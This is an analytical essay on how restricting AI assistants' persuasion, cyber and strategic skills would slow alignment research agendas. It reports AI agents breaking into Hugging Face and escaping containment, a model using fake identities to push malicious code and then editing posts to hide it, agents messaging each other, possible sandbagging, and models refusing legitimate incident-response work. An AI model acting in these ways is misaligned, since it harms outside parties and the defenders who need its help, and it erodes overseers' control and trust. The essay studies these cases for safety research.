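Opus 5 seems nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but worse at finishing exploits, so a developer might be able to keep the first ability and hold back the second. Such an assistant could still review code, explain what is wrong with it and write the fix.

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that researchers had got around Fable's cyber filters. According to Katie Moussouris, a security expert quoted in Willison (2026), the researchers had only got the models to repair flawed code, then turned the output into scripts that test the repairs. She argues that the line between allowed and blocked cyber work is in the wrong place, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes as one continuous job. Removing this ability, she says, would make a model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches.

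The testing takes more exploitation skill for some flaws than for others. The program from the first section opens image files without checking the length of the header. To test a repair, an engineer can make a file with an overlong header and confirm that it crashes the old version but not the new one. Anyone who understood the flaw could do that. But the repair might stop this file and let through a slightly different one, which someone who knows how attackers build such files is more likely to try. Exploitation skill also helps a team decide what to fix first. A team that knows of 500 flaws and has time to fix 50 wants to know which ones an attacker could use.

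Most routine repair would probably continue without exploitation skill, but setting priorities and checking difficult repairs would be harder. Red teaming would be affected most, because a red team often has to show that an attack works before anyone will pay to prevent it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Defenders also have to study attacks that have already happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure, taken credentials and reached some internal data. The security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first sent the log to leading models through their developers' commercial services, but safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open model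 from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it didn't send any of the credentials in the log outside the company.

Hugging Face later named Claude Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work. PromptArmor's *How OpenAI hacked Hugging Face* quotes the company's complaint that the models' filters "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one".

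Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that during an attack "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Delangue's business depends on open models and he has opposed restrictions on them before, but others have had similar trouble. *Open models, open harnesses, open security* describes a team that asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for a security review of its own open-source project. One stopped early, and the other tried to hand the work to a less capable model. Rob T. Lee, who had previously complained about Fable 5's filters, helped write a study of the Hugging Face incident. In advice published by SANS, he recommends testing a capable open model before an attack rather than relying on getting an exemption during one.

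David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, went further, arguing that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do without trouble. But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The day after Delangue's interview appeared, OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own models, running without their usual filters in a test. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the break-in as unsafe, so filters of this kind could have hampered the attack as well as the defence.

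Hugging Face's team needed an assistant that could read exploits, not write them. The models that refused probably knew enough, so the case is evidence against crude filters more than against leaving cyber practice out of training. Forlini cites a report that GLM-5.2 is on a par with Opus 4.8, which rarely completed an exploit in Anthropic's hardest tests. If the two are also similar in cyber skill, which nobody has shown, reading this attack didn't take advanced exploitation skill. But an assistant might not recognise an exploit in a log if its developer had removed exploits from its training data.

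### A separate attacker

A developer could keep the main assistant restricted and have a second model, available only to a small team, play the attacker. This resembles using a separate persuasive model in debate, but an attacker is harder to contain because it needs tools, a network to attack and plenty of time.

Researchers could run a separate attacker only when there was a defence to test, while thousands of copies of the restricted assistant wrote code and ran experiments. The restricted assistant could also build the test network, record the results and repair many of the security holes. Anthropic already has a similar arrangement, with Mythos 5 available only by invitation and Fable 5 available to the public.

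However, keeping a model away from the public doesn't make it safe. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was testing it without filters to measure its full cyber skill, and it broke in while looking for help with the test. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity but decided they didn't need to stop the test causing it. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package server, and they took the server offline. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents then got out through a different flaw. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after it ended.

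The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience later that month, when it ran a hacking challenge 122 times on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of these runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The attempt combined persuasion, cyber and strategic skill, though nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

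AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the cyber filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent think it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. A restricted assistant could help prevent such mistakes by checking the instructions and running the intended solution before each test. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed, so a clear task isn't enough. In September AISI reported that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, carries out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

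People can also gain access to a closely held model. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key in April 2026 that gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody got the weights.

The main benefit of a separate attacker may be that a company can contain it much more strictly, because it has no other work to do. In an invented example, a company has 10,000 assistants doing ordinary work, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of causing a serious security incident, and 50 more doing red teaming, each with a 1 in 100 chance. It can expect 0.1 incidents a day from the ordinary work and 0.5 from the red teaming. Even if restricting the 10,000 assistants prevented all of their incidents, five sixths of the total would remain. If better containment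 also cut the red teamers' chance to 1 in 1,000, the total would fall from 0.6 to 0.05.

The attacker's findings still have to reach the restricted assistant. If filters stop the assistant from reading about attacks, the company will have Hugging Face's problem after every test. To avoid this, the red team could send the assistant a description of the flaw and a file that triggers a crash, but leave out the working exploit.

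The attacker might also underperform on purpose. Anthropic's list of routes includes deliberately poor safety work, and an attacker that reports no way out of a sandbox may be concealing one. A restricted assistant probably couldn't tell, because it couldn't have found the way out either. The company could try attackers from several developers, which are less likely to conceal the same way out, but it would have to keep them from communicating, since agents left messages for one another in both the OpenAI and AISI tests.

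A developer could also split the attacker's skills between two models, one good at hacking and the other at persuasion, and have people decide what information passes between them. Neither model alone would be well equipped for the attack on the open-source project. This approach would work well for testing a sandbox that has no human guard to persuade, but less well for rehearsing a complete attack, because the people in the middle might miss combinations that a single attacker would find.

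## The ranking, and the speed-up a restricted assistant could give

The table ranks the agendas from least to most dependent on the three skills that removal takes away. Proving that gradient descent converges requires none of them, while red teaming requires all three. Each rating reflects how much the work would suffer without a skill, not how much time the skill takes. For example, governance researchers spend little of their time persuading anyone, but persuasion gets a high rating there because a treaty achieves nothing if nobody signs it.

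| Agenda | Persuasion | Cyber | Strategy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification and proof | Low (delivery) | Medium (tool: finding flaws) | Low (tool) | Judged |
| Training experiments | Medium (tool) | Low (tool) | Low (tool) | Judged; cyber partly measured |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Medium (subject) | Low (subject) | Medium (subject) | Judged |
| Oversight by debate | High (tool, subject) | Low | Medium (tool) | Judged; persuasion partly measured |
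| Conceptual theory of agents | High (delivery, subject) | Low | High (tool) | Judged |
| Governance research | High (delivery) | Medium (tool: finding flaws) | High (tool) | Judged |
| Threat modelling and red teaming | High (tool, subject) | High (tool, subject) | High (tool, subject) | Judged |

Only two of the 21 ratings rest on any direct measurement. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 are poor at writing exploits but did well at training experiments, so training experiments can't need much cyber skill. The evidence on persuasion in debate is mixed. Khan and colleagues found that persuasion helped AI judges, but Arcadia Alignment found no measurable gain.

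If low counts as 0, medium as 1 and high as 2, the totals range from 1 each for formal verification and training experiments to 6 for threat modelling and red teaming. Formal verification ranks ahead of training experiments because its one medium rating applies only to proofs about software, not to ordinary mathematics. The scoring is crude because it weights the three skills equally and treats a medium rating as half as serious as a high one. Changing a single rating could easily swap two neighbouring agendas.

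### How firm the order is

Three of the choices behind the table are open to dispute, and each column below changes one of them.

| Agenda | As rated | Subject dependence ignored | Strategy defined broadly | Only exploitation removed from cyber skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification and proof | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Training experiments | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
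| Oversight by debate | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Conceptual theory of agents | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Governance research | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Threat modelling and red teaming | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Subject dependence matters most if the developer filters the subject out of the training data, in which case these ratings may be too low. If training leaves out only practice in the skill, the assistant can still label a flattery feature correctly. Interpretability's rating then drops to 0, which moves it to the top of the ranking, and debate would join it there if a separate model did the arguing.

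Strategic skill, as defined here, doesn't include planning a research project, but if Yudkowsky is right that both are the same kind of search, a developer may not be able to separate them. Strategy would then be high in every row, because a 48-hour search through training methods and a proof of millions of lines both need a plan. The five least dependent agendas would all end up at 3 or 4. Their order would hardly matter, because an assistant without strategic skill couldn't plan and so would be of little use.

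The last column assumes that the developer removes the assistant's ability to exploit flaws but not its ability to find them. Formal verification falls to 0, and governance ties with conceptual theory. Red teaming stays the same, because a red team often has to show that an attack works. A developer could also keep persuasion and strategy and remove only exploitation. Red teaming would then be the only work affected much, but the assistant could still persuade an engineer to open the sandbox.

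Threat modelling and red teaming rank last whichever choice one makes. The order at the top depends much more on that choice, though restricting the assistant would take away little of the speed-up for the agendas there.

### Readiness for automation gives a different order

An agenda can be hard to automate for reasons unrelated to persuasion, cyber or strategic skill. In 2026 a researcher who was moving into technical AI safety published a ranking of ten fields by how soon AI would take over the whole research process. The ranking assumes an AI with superhuman coding and reasoning. Each field gets up to five points for feedback quality, meaning how easily people can verify the results, and up to five for leading AI companies' economic incentive to automate it. The author calls the ranking rough and the scores educated guesses.

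Six of the ten fields have a fairly close match among the agendas here. The two right-hand columns rank these matches from 1 to 6, where 1 is the most automatable field in one column and the least dependent agenda in the other. The matching is a judgement, and formal verification is left out because the author didn't rank it.

| Field, and matching agenda | Feedback | Incentive | Order by automatability | Order by dependence |
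|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight (debate) | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| AI control (red teaming) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Model organisms (training experiments) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Technical governance | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent foundations (conceptual theory) | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

Both orders put interpretability second and governance fifth, but the other four fields don't match well. The rank correlation between the two orders is only 0.26, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). With six fields, that could easily be chance.

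The ranking by automatability and the speed-up from a restricted assistant differ most for AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work safely from a model that may be hostile. AI control ranks third by automatability, partly because good test environments already exist. But a control experiment needs a model to play the attacker, and a restricted assistant would do this badly. Training experiments place higher by speed-up than by automatability. Researchers who build a "model organism", a model deliberately misaligned for study, know exactly what is wrong with it, so they can check their results. The author gives the field only two points for incentive, expecting companies to prefer more profitable research.

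Incentive accounts for much of the disagreement. The correlation rises to about 0.64 when we use feedback quality alone. It still covers only six fields, but the link is plausible because nobody has to be persuaded to accept a result when a test can settle whether it is right.

*We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, instead distinguishes two kinds of automation. In "pipeline automation", AI carries out a procedure that people designed, such as labelling every feature in a network. In "research automation", AI also comes up with the ideas. The post expects AI to do much of the technical work on evaluations and monitoring before it can help meaningfully with threat modelling. The dependence ranking would also put threat modelling after that work. But the post expects automating red teaming to be simpler than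 automating AI research in general, because the job is narrow and has a clear objective. So red teaming may be one of the easier jobs to give to AI, even though it is the one a restricted assistant is least able to do.

The two kinds of gap may also change differently over time. According to the ten-field ranking, once AI can automate one field, the others won't be far behind, because so many research skills are shared. Better models would therefore narrow the gaps in automatability. They would narrow a gap caused by removing a skill only if the skill came back, which would mean the removal had failed.

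### Why a small blocked share costs so much

Neither ranking gives the size of the loss. For that one needs to know how much of the work the assistant can't do. Let each task take up a share w of the time that a project needs without AI, and let AI make that task g times faster. The time left is the sum of the shares, each divided by its own g, so

overall speed-up = 1 / (w₁/g₁ + w₂/g₂ + … + wₙ/gₙ)

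If AI makes every task 10 times faster, a 100-day project takes 10 days. But if 10 of the original 100 days need a skill the assistant lacks, a person has to do that work at the old speed. The other 90 days shrink to 9, so the project takes 19 days and runs only 5.3 times faster. If 40 days get no help, the project takes 40 + 6 = 46 days, a speed-up of 2.2 times.

The blocked tasks take up most of the new schedule, because a task that has become 10 times faster takes up very little of it. In the example, 10 of the 19 days go on what used to be a tenth of the job. Averaging the speeds therefore overstates the gain, since nine tenths of the work at 10 times the ordinary speed and one tenth at the ordinary speed averages 9.1 times. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors when part of it has to run in sequence.

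Making the assistant faster doesn't help much either. At 100 times the speed on everything it can do, the project with 10 blocked days would still take 10.9 days, and the one with 40 blocked days 40.6. An unrestricted assistant at that speed would finish in one day. Removing the skills therefore gives up more of the speed-up an unrestricted assistant could provide as models improve.

In the simplest case, a missing skill blocks the assistant from helping with a task at all. But the assistant may still be some help. If it makes the 10 affected days of work twice as fast, the overall speed-up is 7.1 instead of 5.3. It may also do harm by confidently making a mistake, such as writing an inspection plan that ignores how governments will adapt. If people need 20 days in total to discover the mistake and do the 10 days of work properly, the speed-up drops to 3.4. An assistant that refuses a task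 can therefore be better than one that does it badly.

### People and second models

The simplest remedy is to put more people on the blocked tasks. If four people can divide them cleanly, 10 blocked days become 2.5 and the speed-up rises from 5.3 to 8.7. Likewise, 40 blocked days become 10 and the speed-up rises from 2.2 to 6.3. Some of this work divides well, such as briefing officials in different countries, but thinking of the one attack everybody has missed probably doesn't.

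A laboratory can also run several projects at once. While the assistant spends 9 days on one project, a researcher can spend 10 days on the blocked part of another. Each project still takes 19 days, but she completes one every 10 days, so her output is 10 times what it was. That would remove the loss, as long as she has nothing else to do. If she also has to spend 5 days checking the assistant's work on each project, she completes one every 15 days. With 40 blocked days per project and no checking, she completes one every 40 days, which is only 2.5 times her old output.

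A second, unrestricted model could do the blocked tasks under close guard. Suppose it is also 10 times faster than a person, but the extra precautions add 5 days per project. With 10 blocked days, the project takes 1 + 9 + 5 = 15 days, only slightly less than the 19 it would take if a person did the blocked tasks. With 40 blocked days, it takes 4 + 6 + 5 = 15 days instead of 46. The second model therefore saves much more time when the blocked share is large. But in those agendas it would also do much of the research, so the laboratory would be relying on the guards more than on removal.

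### Illustrative figures for each agenda

The next table combines automatability and dependence. All the inputs are invented. An assistant with every skill makes all the work 10 times faster in agendas where results are easy to check, 5 times faster where they are harder to check or vary a lot, and twice as fast where people can only argue about them. The blocked shares roughly follow the ratings, adjusted for how much of the work needs the missing skills. People do the blocked tasks at their ordinary speed.

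| Agenda | Speed-up with every skill | Blocked share | Speed-up when restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification and proof | 10 | 2% | 8.5 |
| Training experiments | 10 | 5% | 6.9 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 5 | 10% | 3.6 |
| Oversight by debate | 5 | 15% | 3.1 |
| Conceptual theory of agents | 2 | 40% | 1.4 |
| Governance research | 5 | 40% | 1.9 |
| Threat modelling and red teaming | 5 | 70% | 1.3 |

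On these figures, conceptual theory keeps about 70 per cent of the speed it would have with an unrestricted assistant, roughly the same as interpretability, although it depends far more on the missing skills. It doesn't lose more because even an unrestricted assistant wouldn't have made it much faster. Red teaming keeps only about a quarter of its speed. Removing the skills slows an agenda most when AI could otherwise have sped it up a great deal and a large share of the work is blocked.

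Governance also overtakes conceptual theory, despite its worse rating, because an assistant can compare laws and collect evidence quickly with or without the three skills. The order in the middle of the table is sensitive to the guesses. If the blocked share in interpretability were 20 per cent instead of 10, interpretability's speed-up would be 2.8, below that of debate.

### How uneven AI help already is

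Nobody has measured these shares and factors for alignment research. Measurements of AI research more generally show that AI help is very uneven, even when nobody has deliberately removed a skill.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better agents may not account for all of the increase.

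The type of task mattered more than its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the work of monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the work of writing code to run and serve finished models. Neither job calls for much persuasion, hacking or outguessing of opponents, so something else makes the second one hard.

We can roughly convert a success rate into a speed-up if we assume that checking an agent's attempt takes a tenth of the time a person would need for the task, and that a person redoes every failure from the beginning. A task with success rate p then takes 0.1 + (1 − p) of its original time. Work on monitoring goes 3.2 times faster, and work on serving code only 1.2 times faster. A project split evenly between them takes 0.58 of its original time, a speed-up of 1.7. If the assistant were also blocked from a tenth of that project,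 the speed-up would fall to 1.6.

That is a loss of about 7 per cent, whereas blocking a tenth of the work in the earlier example removed nearly half of the speed-up. While agents still fail at so many tasks, one more makes little difference. Removing these skills may therefore reduce the speed-up fairly little now but much more as agents improve. That may happen soon, since success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

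EconoTimes also reports a survey in which the median researcher said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the coding agents. As a rough guide to the overall gain, if output is proportional to headcount, the agents must make the remaining people at least 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as productive. This matches the figure above partly by luck, since the allowance for checking used there was invented, but both figures are far below 10.

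Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. In October it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of those standards on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output if a person had submitted it.

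The models may have done less than 65 per cent of the work, because they may have met the easier requirements and because somebody has to find the faults before fixing them. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at those that called for judgement. They could suggest promising directions for research but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of answers so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A confident mistake like this can waste more time than a refusal, and a lack of persuasion, cyber or strategic skill doesn't explain it.

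A newer round in November tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and had a similar outcome. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general ability.

For agendas near the top of the ranking, then, weak research judgement probably holds an assistant back more currently than removing its persuasion, cyber and strategic skills would. Mathematics may be a partial exception. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A proof checker also catches most of the mistakes that poor judgement lets through, except those in the specification.

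Researchers could replace the invented shares with real ones. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a US database of jobs and their tasks, lists over sixty tasks done at a leading AI company. It rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective and suggests improving them by surveying researchers about how much AI helps with each task, or by sorting records of AI use by task.

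An alignment team could keep a similar list and record how many hours each task takes, which would give w. It could then give the same tasks to a restricted and an unrestricted assistant to estimate g. Epoch AI split tasks whose parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times. The alignment team would instead split a task whenever one part needs a skill the restricted assistant lacks, so "run a debate experiment" would become "write the training code" and "argue one side". A few weeks of records from one red team and one interpretability team would show whether 70 and 10 per cent are roughly right.

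## Whether the field would drift toward the agendas that are served

On the invented figures above, a restricted assistant makes interpretability research 3.6 times faster but red teaming only 1.3 times faster. Some researchers would probably leave red teaming, or never take it up, because of this difference. This would be drift, meaning a shift of researchers, money and attention toward the agendas that restricted assistants help most.

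With an assistant, a doctoral student who needs three papers to graduate might finish a training experiment in two months but spend most of a year on a threat model of how an agent could corrupt its own monitor. She may well choose the experiments even if she thinks the threat model matters more. Her supervisor has a similar incentive if grant committees count papers. Each experiment also leaves behind code and data that make the next one faster to finish, which widens the gap.

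Funding can widen the gap further. Suppose two agendas start with equal numbers of researchers, and an assistant makes one 5.3 times faster and the other 2.2 times faster, as in the earlier examples where 10 and 40 per cent of the work was blocked. The faster agenda publishes 2.4 times as much per person. If a funder divides each year's money in proportion to the previous year's papers, and researchers move with the funding, the faster agenda has 71 per cent of them after one year, 85 per cent after two and 93 per cent after three, even if nobody thinks the slower agenda matters less.

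### When the slower agenda should gain researchers

The field might make the most progress by moving people into the slower agenda instead, and a simple model from economics shows when this would be the case.

Let L₁ and L₂ be the numbers of researchers in the two agendas and S₁ and S₂ the speed-ups, so that the agendas produce S₁L₁ and S₂L₂. Suppose the field's progress is

P = [(S₁L₁)^a + (S₂L₂)^a]^(1/a), where a = 1 − 1/σ

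Here σ (sigma) measures how easily one agenda's results can replace the other's. If σ is very large, a is close to 1 and progress is the sum of the two outputs. If σ is close to 0, progress is close to the smaller output, however large the other one is.

Progress is greatest when one more researcher would add the same amount to either agenda, because otherwise it would help to move someone. Differentiating P with respect to L₁ and L₂ and setting the results equal gives

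S₁^a L₁^(a−1) = S₂^a L₂^(a−1)

which rearranges to

L₁/L₂ = (S₁/S₂)^(a/(1−a)) = (S₁/S₂)^(σ−1)

With speed-ups of 5.3 and 2.2, S₁/S₂ is 2.4.

| σ | Researchers in the faster agenda | Its output, relative to the slower agenda's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 50% | 2.4 times |
| 2 | 71% | 5.8 times |
| 5 | 97% | 81 times |

When the elasticity of substitution between the agendas is above 1, they are substitutes. For example, a company might catch an agent that sabotages code either by reading its activations or by having a second model criticise its work. If either method is good enough on its own, the company should put most of its people on the one that is improving faster.

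If the elasticity of substitution between two agendas is below 1, they are complements. Suppose one team lists ways out of a sandbox and another builds and tests defences against them. Once the second team has dealt with every route on the list, finding another route adds much more than running another experiment. Speeding up the second team makes the list run out sooner, so the company should move people to the first.

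The faster agenda produces more in every row, even the one where most researchers work in the slower agenda. A rising share of papers on interpretability therefore wouldn't prove that people were moving into it.

Threat modelling and training experiments look like complements, though this is a judgement and not a measurement. The assistants in Chen and colleagues' experiments could train away only failures that somebody already knew how to measure. But the formula describes a field in which people go where they are most useful. The doctoral student answers to a hiring committee, and if it counts every paper equally, she will behave as though σ were infinite. Even if the field needed 61 per cent of its researchers in the slower agenda, they could still choose the faster one.

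### Evidence from other sciences

The best-known evidence of a conflict like this comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, 310,957 papers (0.75 per cent) whose researchers had used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and began leading projects 1.37 years earlier.

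Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by using another model to place each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Samples of AI papers covered a range 4.63 per cent narrower than samples of other papers, and their range was narrower in more than 70 per cent of over two hundred sub-fields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 per cent less likely to engage with each other's work, which suggests that many researchers work near one popular result without building on each other's research.

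Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated where data were plentiful and was almost unrelated to funding priorities. They suspect a feedback loop, which Zhao (2026) describes in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*. In this loop, popular problems lead people to build large data sets, the data sets make AI tools attractive, and the resulting advances draw in more scientists. Alignment benchmarks could have the same effect, since an AI assistant can start work immediately on a failure that already has a benchmark.

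The 4.63 per cent figure has several limitations. It compares AI papers with other papers rather than science before and after AI, and the problems that suit AI may always have covered a narrower range. Abstracts that share terms such as "neural network" may also lie closer together whatever their subject. The definition of AI is broad enough to include principal component analysis, a statistical technique much older than modern AI. Papers that cite an AI paper also cover a range 3.46 per cent wider than those that cite other work. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

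Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, found a similar concentration with a different method. Among 227 million scholarly works, they separated those that used AI as a research method from those that only discussed it. In most fields, the share of works on the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher among those that used AI than among the rest. This makes it less likely that the narrowing is an artefact of one measure, but this study, too, compares kinds of paper.

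Studies that follow a whole field over time have found something different. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured topic diversity by how much the vocabulary of randomly chosen papers overlapped, using 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. Diversity hardly changed in physics and mathematics. It seemed to fall sharply in the health and life sciences after 2022, but most of the fall disappeared when they removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licences and contributors' roles. In computer science, diversity fell almost linearly from 2015, slowing slightly after 2021. They attribute this decline to researchers gathering around deep learning and generative AI.

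The field closest to alignment was therefore narrowing years before anyone had a capable AI research assistant, so similar narrowing in alignment wouldn't by itself be evidence against removal. But the data end in 2025, when AI mostly helped with parts of a project, so they can't show what happens when an assistant runs whole experiments.

Other studies differ on the direction of the effect. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI score higher on measures of creativity, even when computer science is excluded. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that language models first widened the range of medical research and then narrowed it.

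### What AlphaFold did to biology

AlphaFold2 is a cleaner test because it arrived suddenly. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins, each of which might have taken a laboratory months or years to work out. Economists could then compare what biologists did before and after the release.

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well with those it predicts badly. For a protein that AlphaFold2 covers fully, laboratories deposited 41 per cent more experimental structures after its release, and 64 per cent more follow-up structures of proteins they had already solved. They didn't deposit more first structures of unsolved proteins, and the proteins they did solve for the first time tended to be more closely related to known ones. Structures with new folds became less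 common. Mohnen and Gans point out that later AI systems will be trained on the results of today's experiments, so the next system may also predict familiar proteins best.

Hill and Stein, in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, looked at the same release and found that the total rate of experimental structures hardly changed. Both results can be true, because the 41 per cent rise is relative to proteins that AlphaFold2 covers badly. But in the wider research that uses structures, Hill and Stein found that basic research on proteins with no earlier structure grew by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins that had one. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, likewise report that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after the release.

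AlphaFold2 thus seems to have led researchers who solve structures toward familiar proteins and other biologists toward neglected ones. The other biologists had been waiting for structures, and once structures were available, they could study proteins that had been out of reach. Making experiments easier to run would help threat modellers in this way only if a lack of experiments were holding them back. In alignment, experimenters are more often waiting for someone to say which failures to test for.

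*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises theoretical models by Gans in which a moderately capable AI makes familiar work easier, so scientists do more of it, and only a highly capable AI leads them to attempt more novel work. If these models are right, some drift in ordinary science may reverse as AI improves. Drift caused by removing capabilities would not reverse, because the blocked tasks would stay blocked.

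### Where alignment researchers work now

Measuring drift requires a baseline, and the available counts are poor. A 2026 project used a language model to classify every paper accepted since 2019 at the leading machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It found 2,328 papers on AI safety, whose share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. The categories below are the closest matches to the agendas discussed here, though the project had no category for formal verification.

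| Category | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Red teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1% |

These figures count papers, and a count of staff looks very different. A 2025 count of organisations put full-time staff at about 600 in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. So nearly half the people worked in an area that produced about 1 per cent of the conference papers. Governance researchers mostly write reports rather than conference papers, and theorists of agents often publish on forums. The staff count can't replace the paper count, though, because its largest technical categories include "miscellaneous" and "LLM safety", and its figures are estimates from team pages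 and published work.

The conference figures show that the field can change quickly. Adversarial robustness, which studies inputs designed to fool a model, was the largest category from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Restricted assistants can't have caused the change, since AI couldn't yet do much research.

### Drift that removal would not cause

The table applies the formula to the invented speed-ups from the previous section. Each row gives the share of researchers in one slower agenda when the rest work on training experiments. Comparing threat modelling with conceptual theory helps separate the effect of removing skills from the effect of work being easy to check.

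| Slower agenda | Assistant | Share if σ = 2 | Share if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual theory | Unrestricted | 17% | 69% |
| Conceptual theory | Restricted | 17% | 69% |
| Threat modelling and red teaming | Unrestricted | 33% | 59% |
| Threat modelling and red teaming | Restricted | 16% | 70% |

Removing persuasion, cyber and strategic skill from an AI assistant makes no visible difference to conceptual theory. An unrestricted assistant speeds up training experiments 5 times as much as theory, and a restricted one 4.8 times as much. If theorists leave, it will be because their tasks are fuzzy, which makes them hard for any AI to do and hard for a committee to judge, so lifting every restriction wouldn't bring the theorists back.

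For threat modelling and red teaming, removal is the main cause. It halves the agenda's share if results can easily replace each other. If they can't, it raises the share the agenda should have from 59 to 70 per cent, while the work becomes less rewarding for each researcher.

In the ranking of ten fields, companies also had a strong incentive to automate AI control, which includes much of red teaming, but very little to automate agent foundations. Companies need to know whether outsiders can break their safeguards, so they will probably keep paying for red teams. They can also give those teams unrestricted versions of their own models. Red teaming might then keep as many researchers but move inside the companies, while academics who have only the public models turn to other subjects. Fewer independent researchers would then be able to check what the companies report.

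Researchers can also drift without changing agendas. A theorist who studies the off-switch game might spend more time on algebra, because her AI assistant can do it in minutes, and less time looking for moves that the equations leave out. A count of researchers by agenda would not show this shift, because she would still be listed under conceptual theory.

For now, removal probably causes very little drift. Blocking a tenth of a project lowers its speed-up only from 1.7 to 1.6, according to the rough estimate based on OpenAI's agents. With σ at 2, that difference would move about 2% of researchers.

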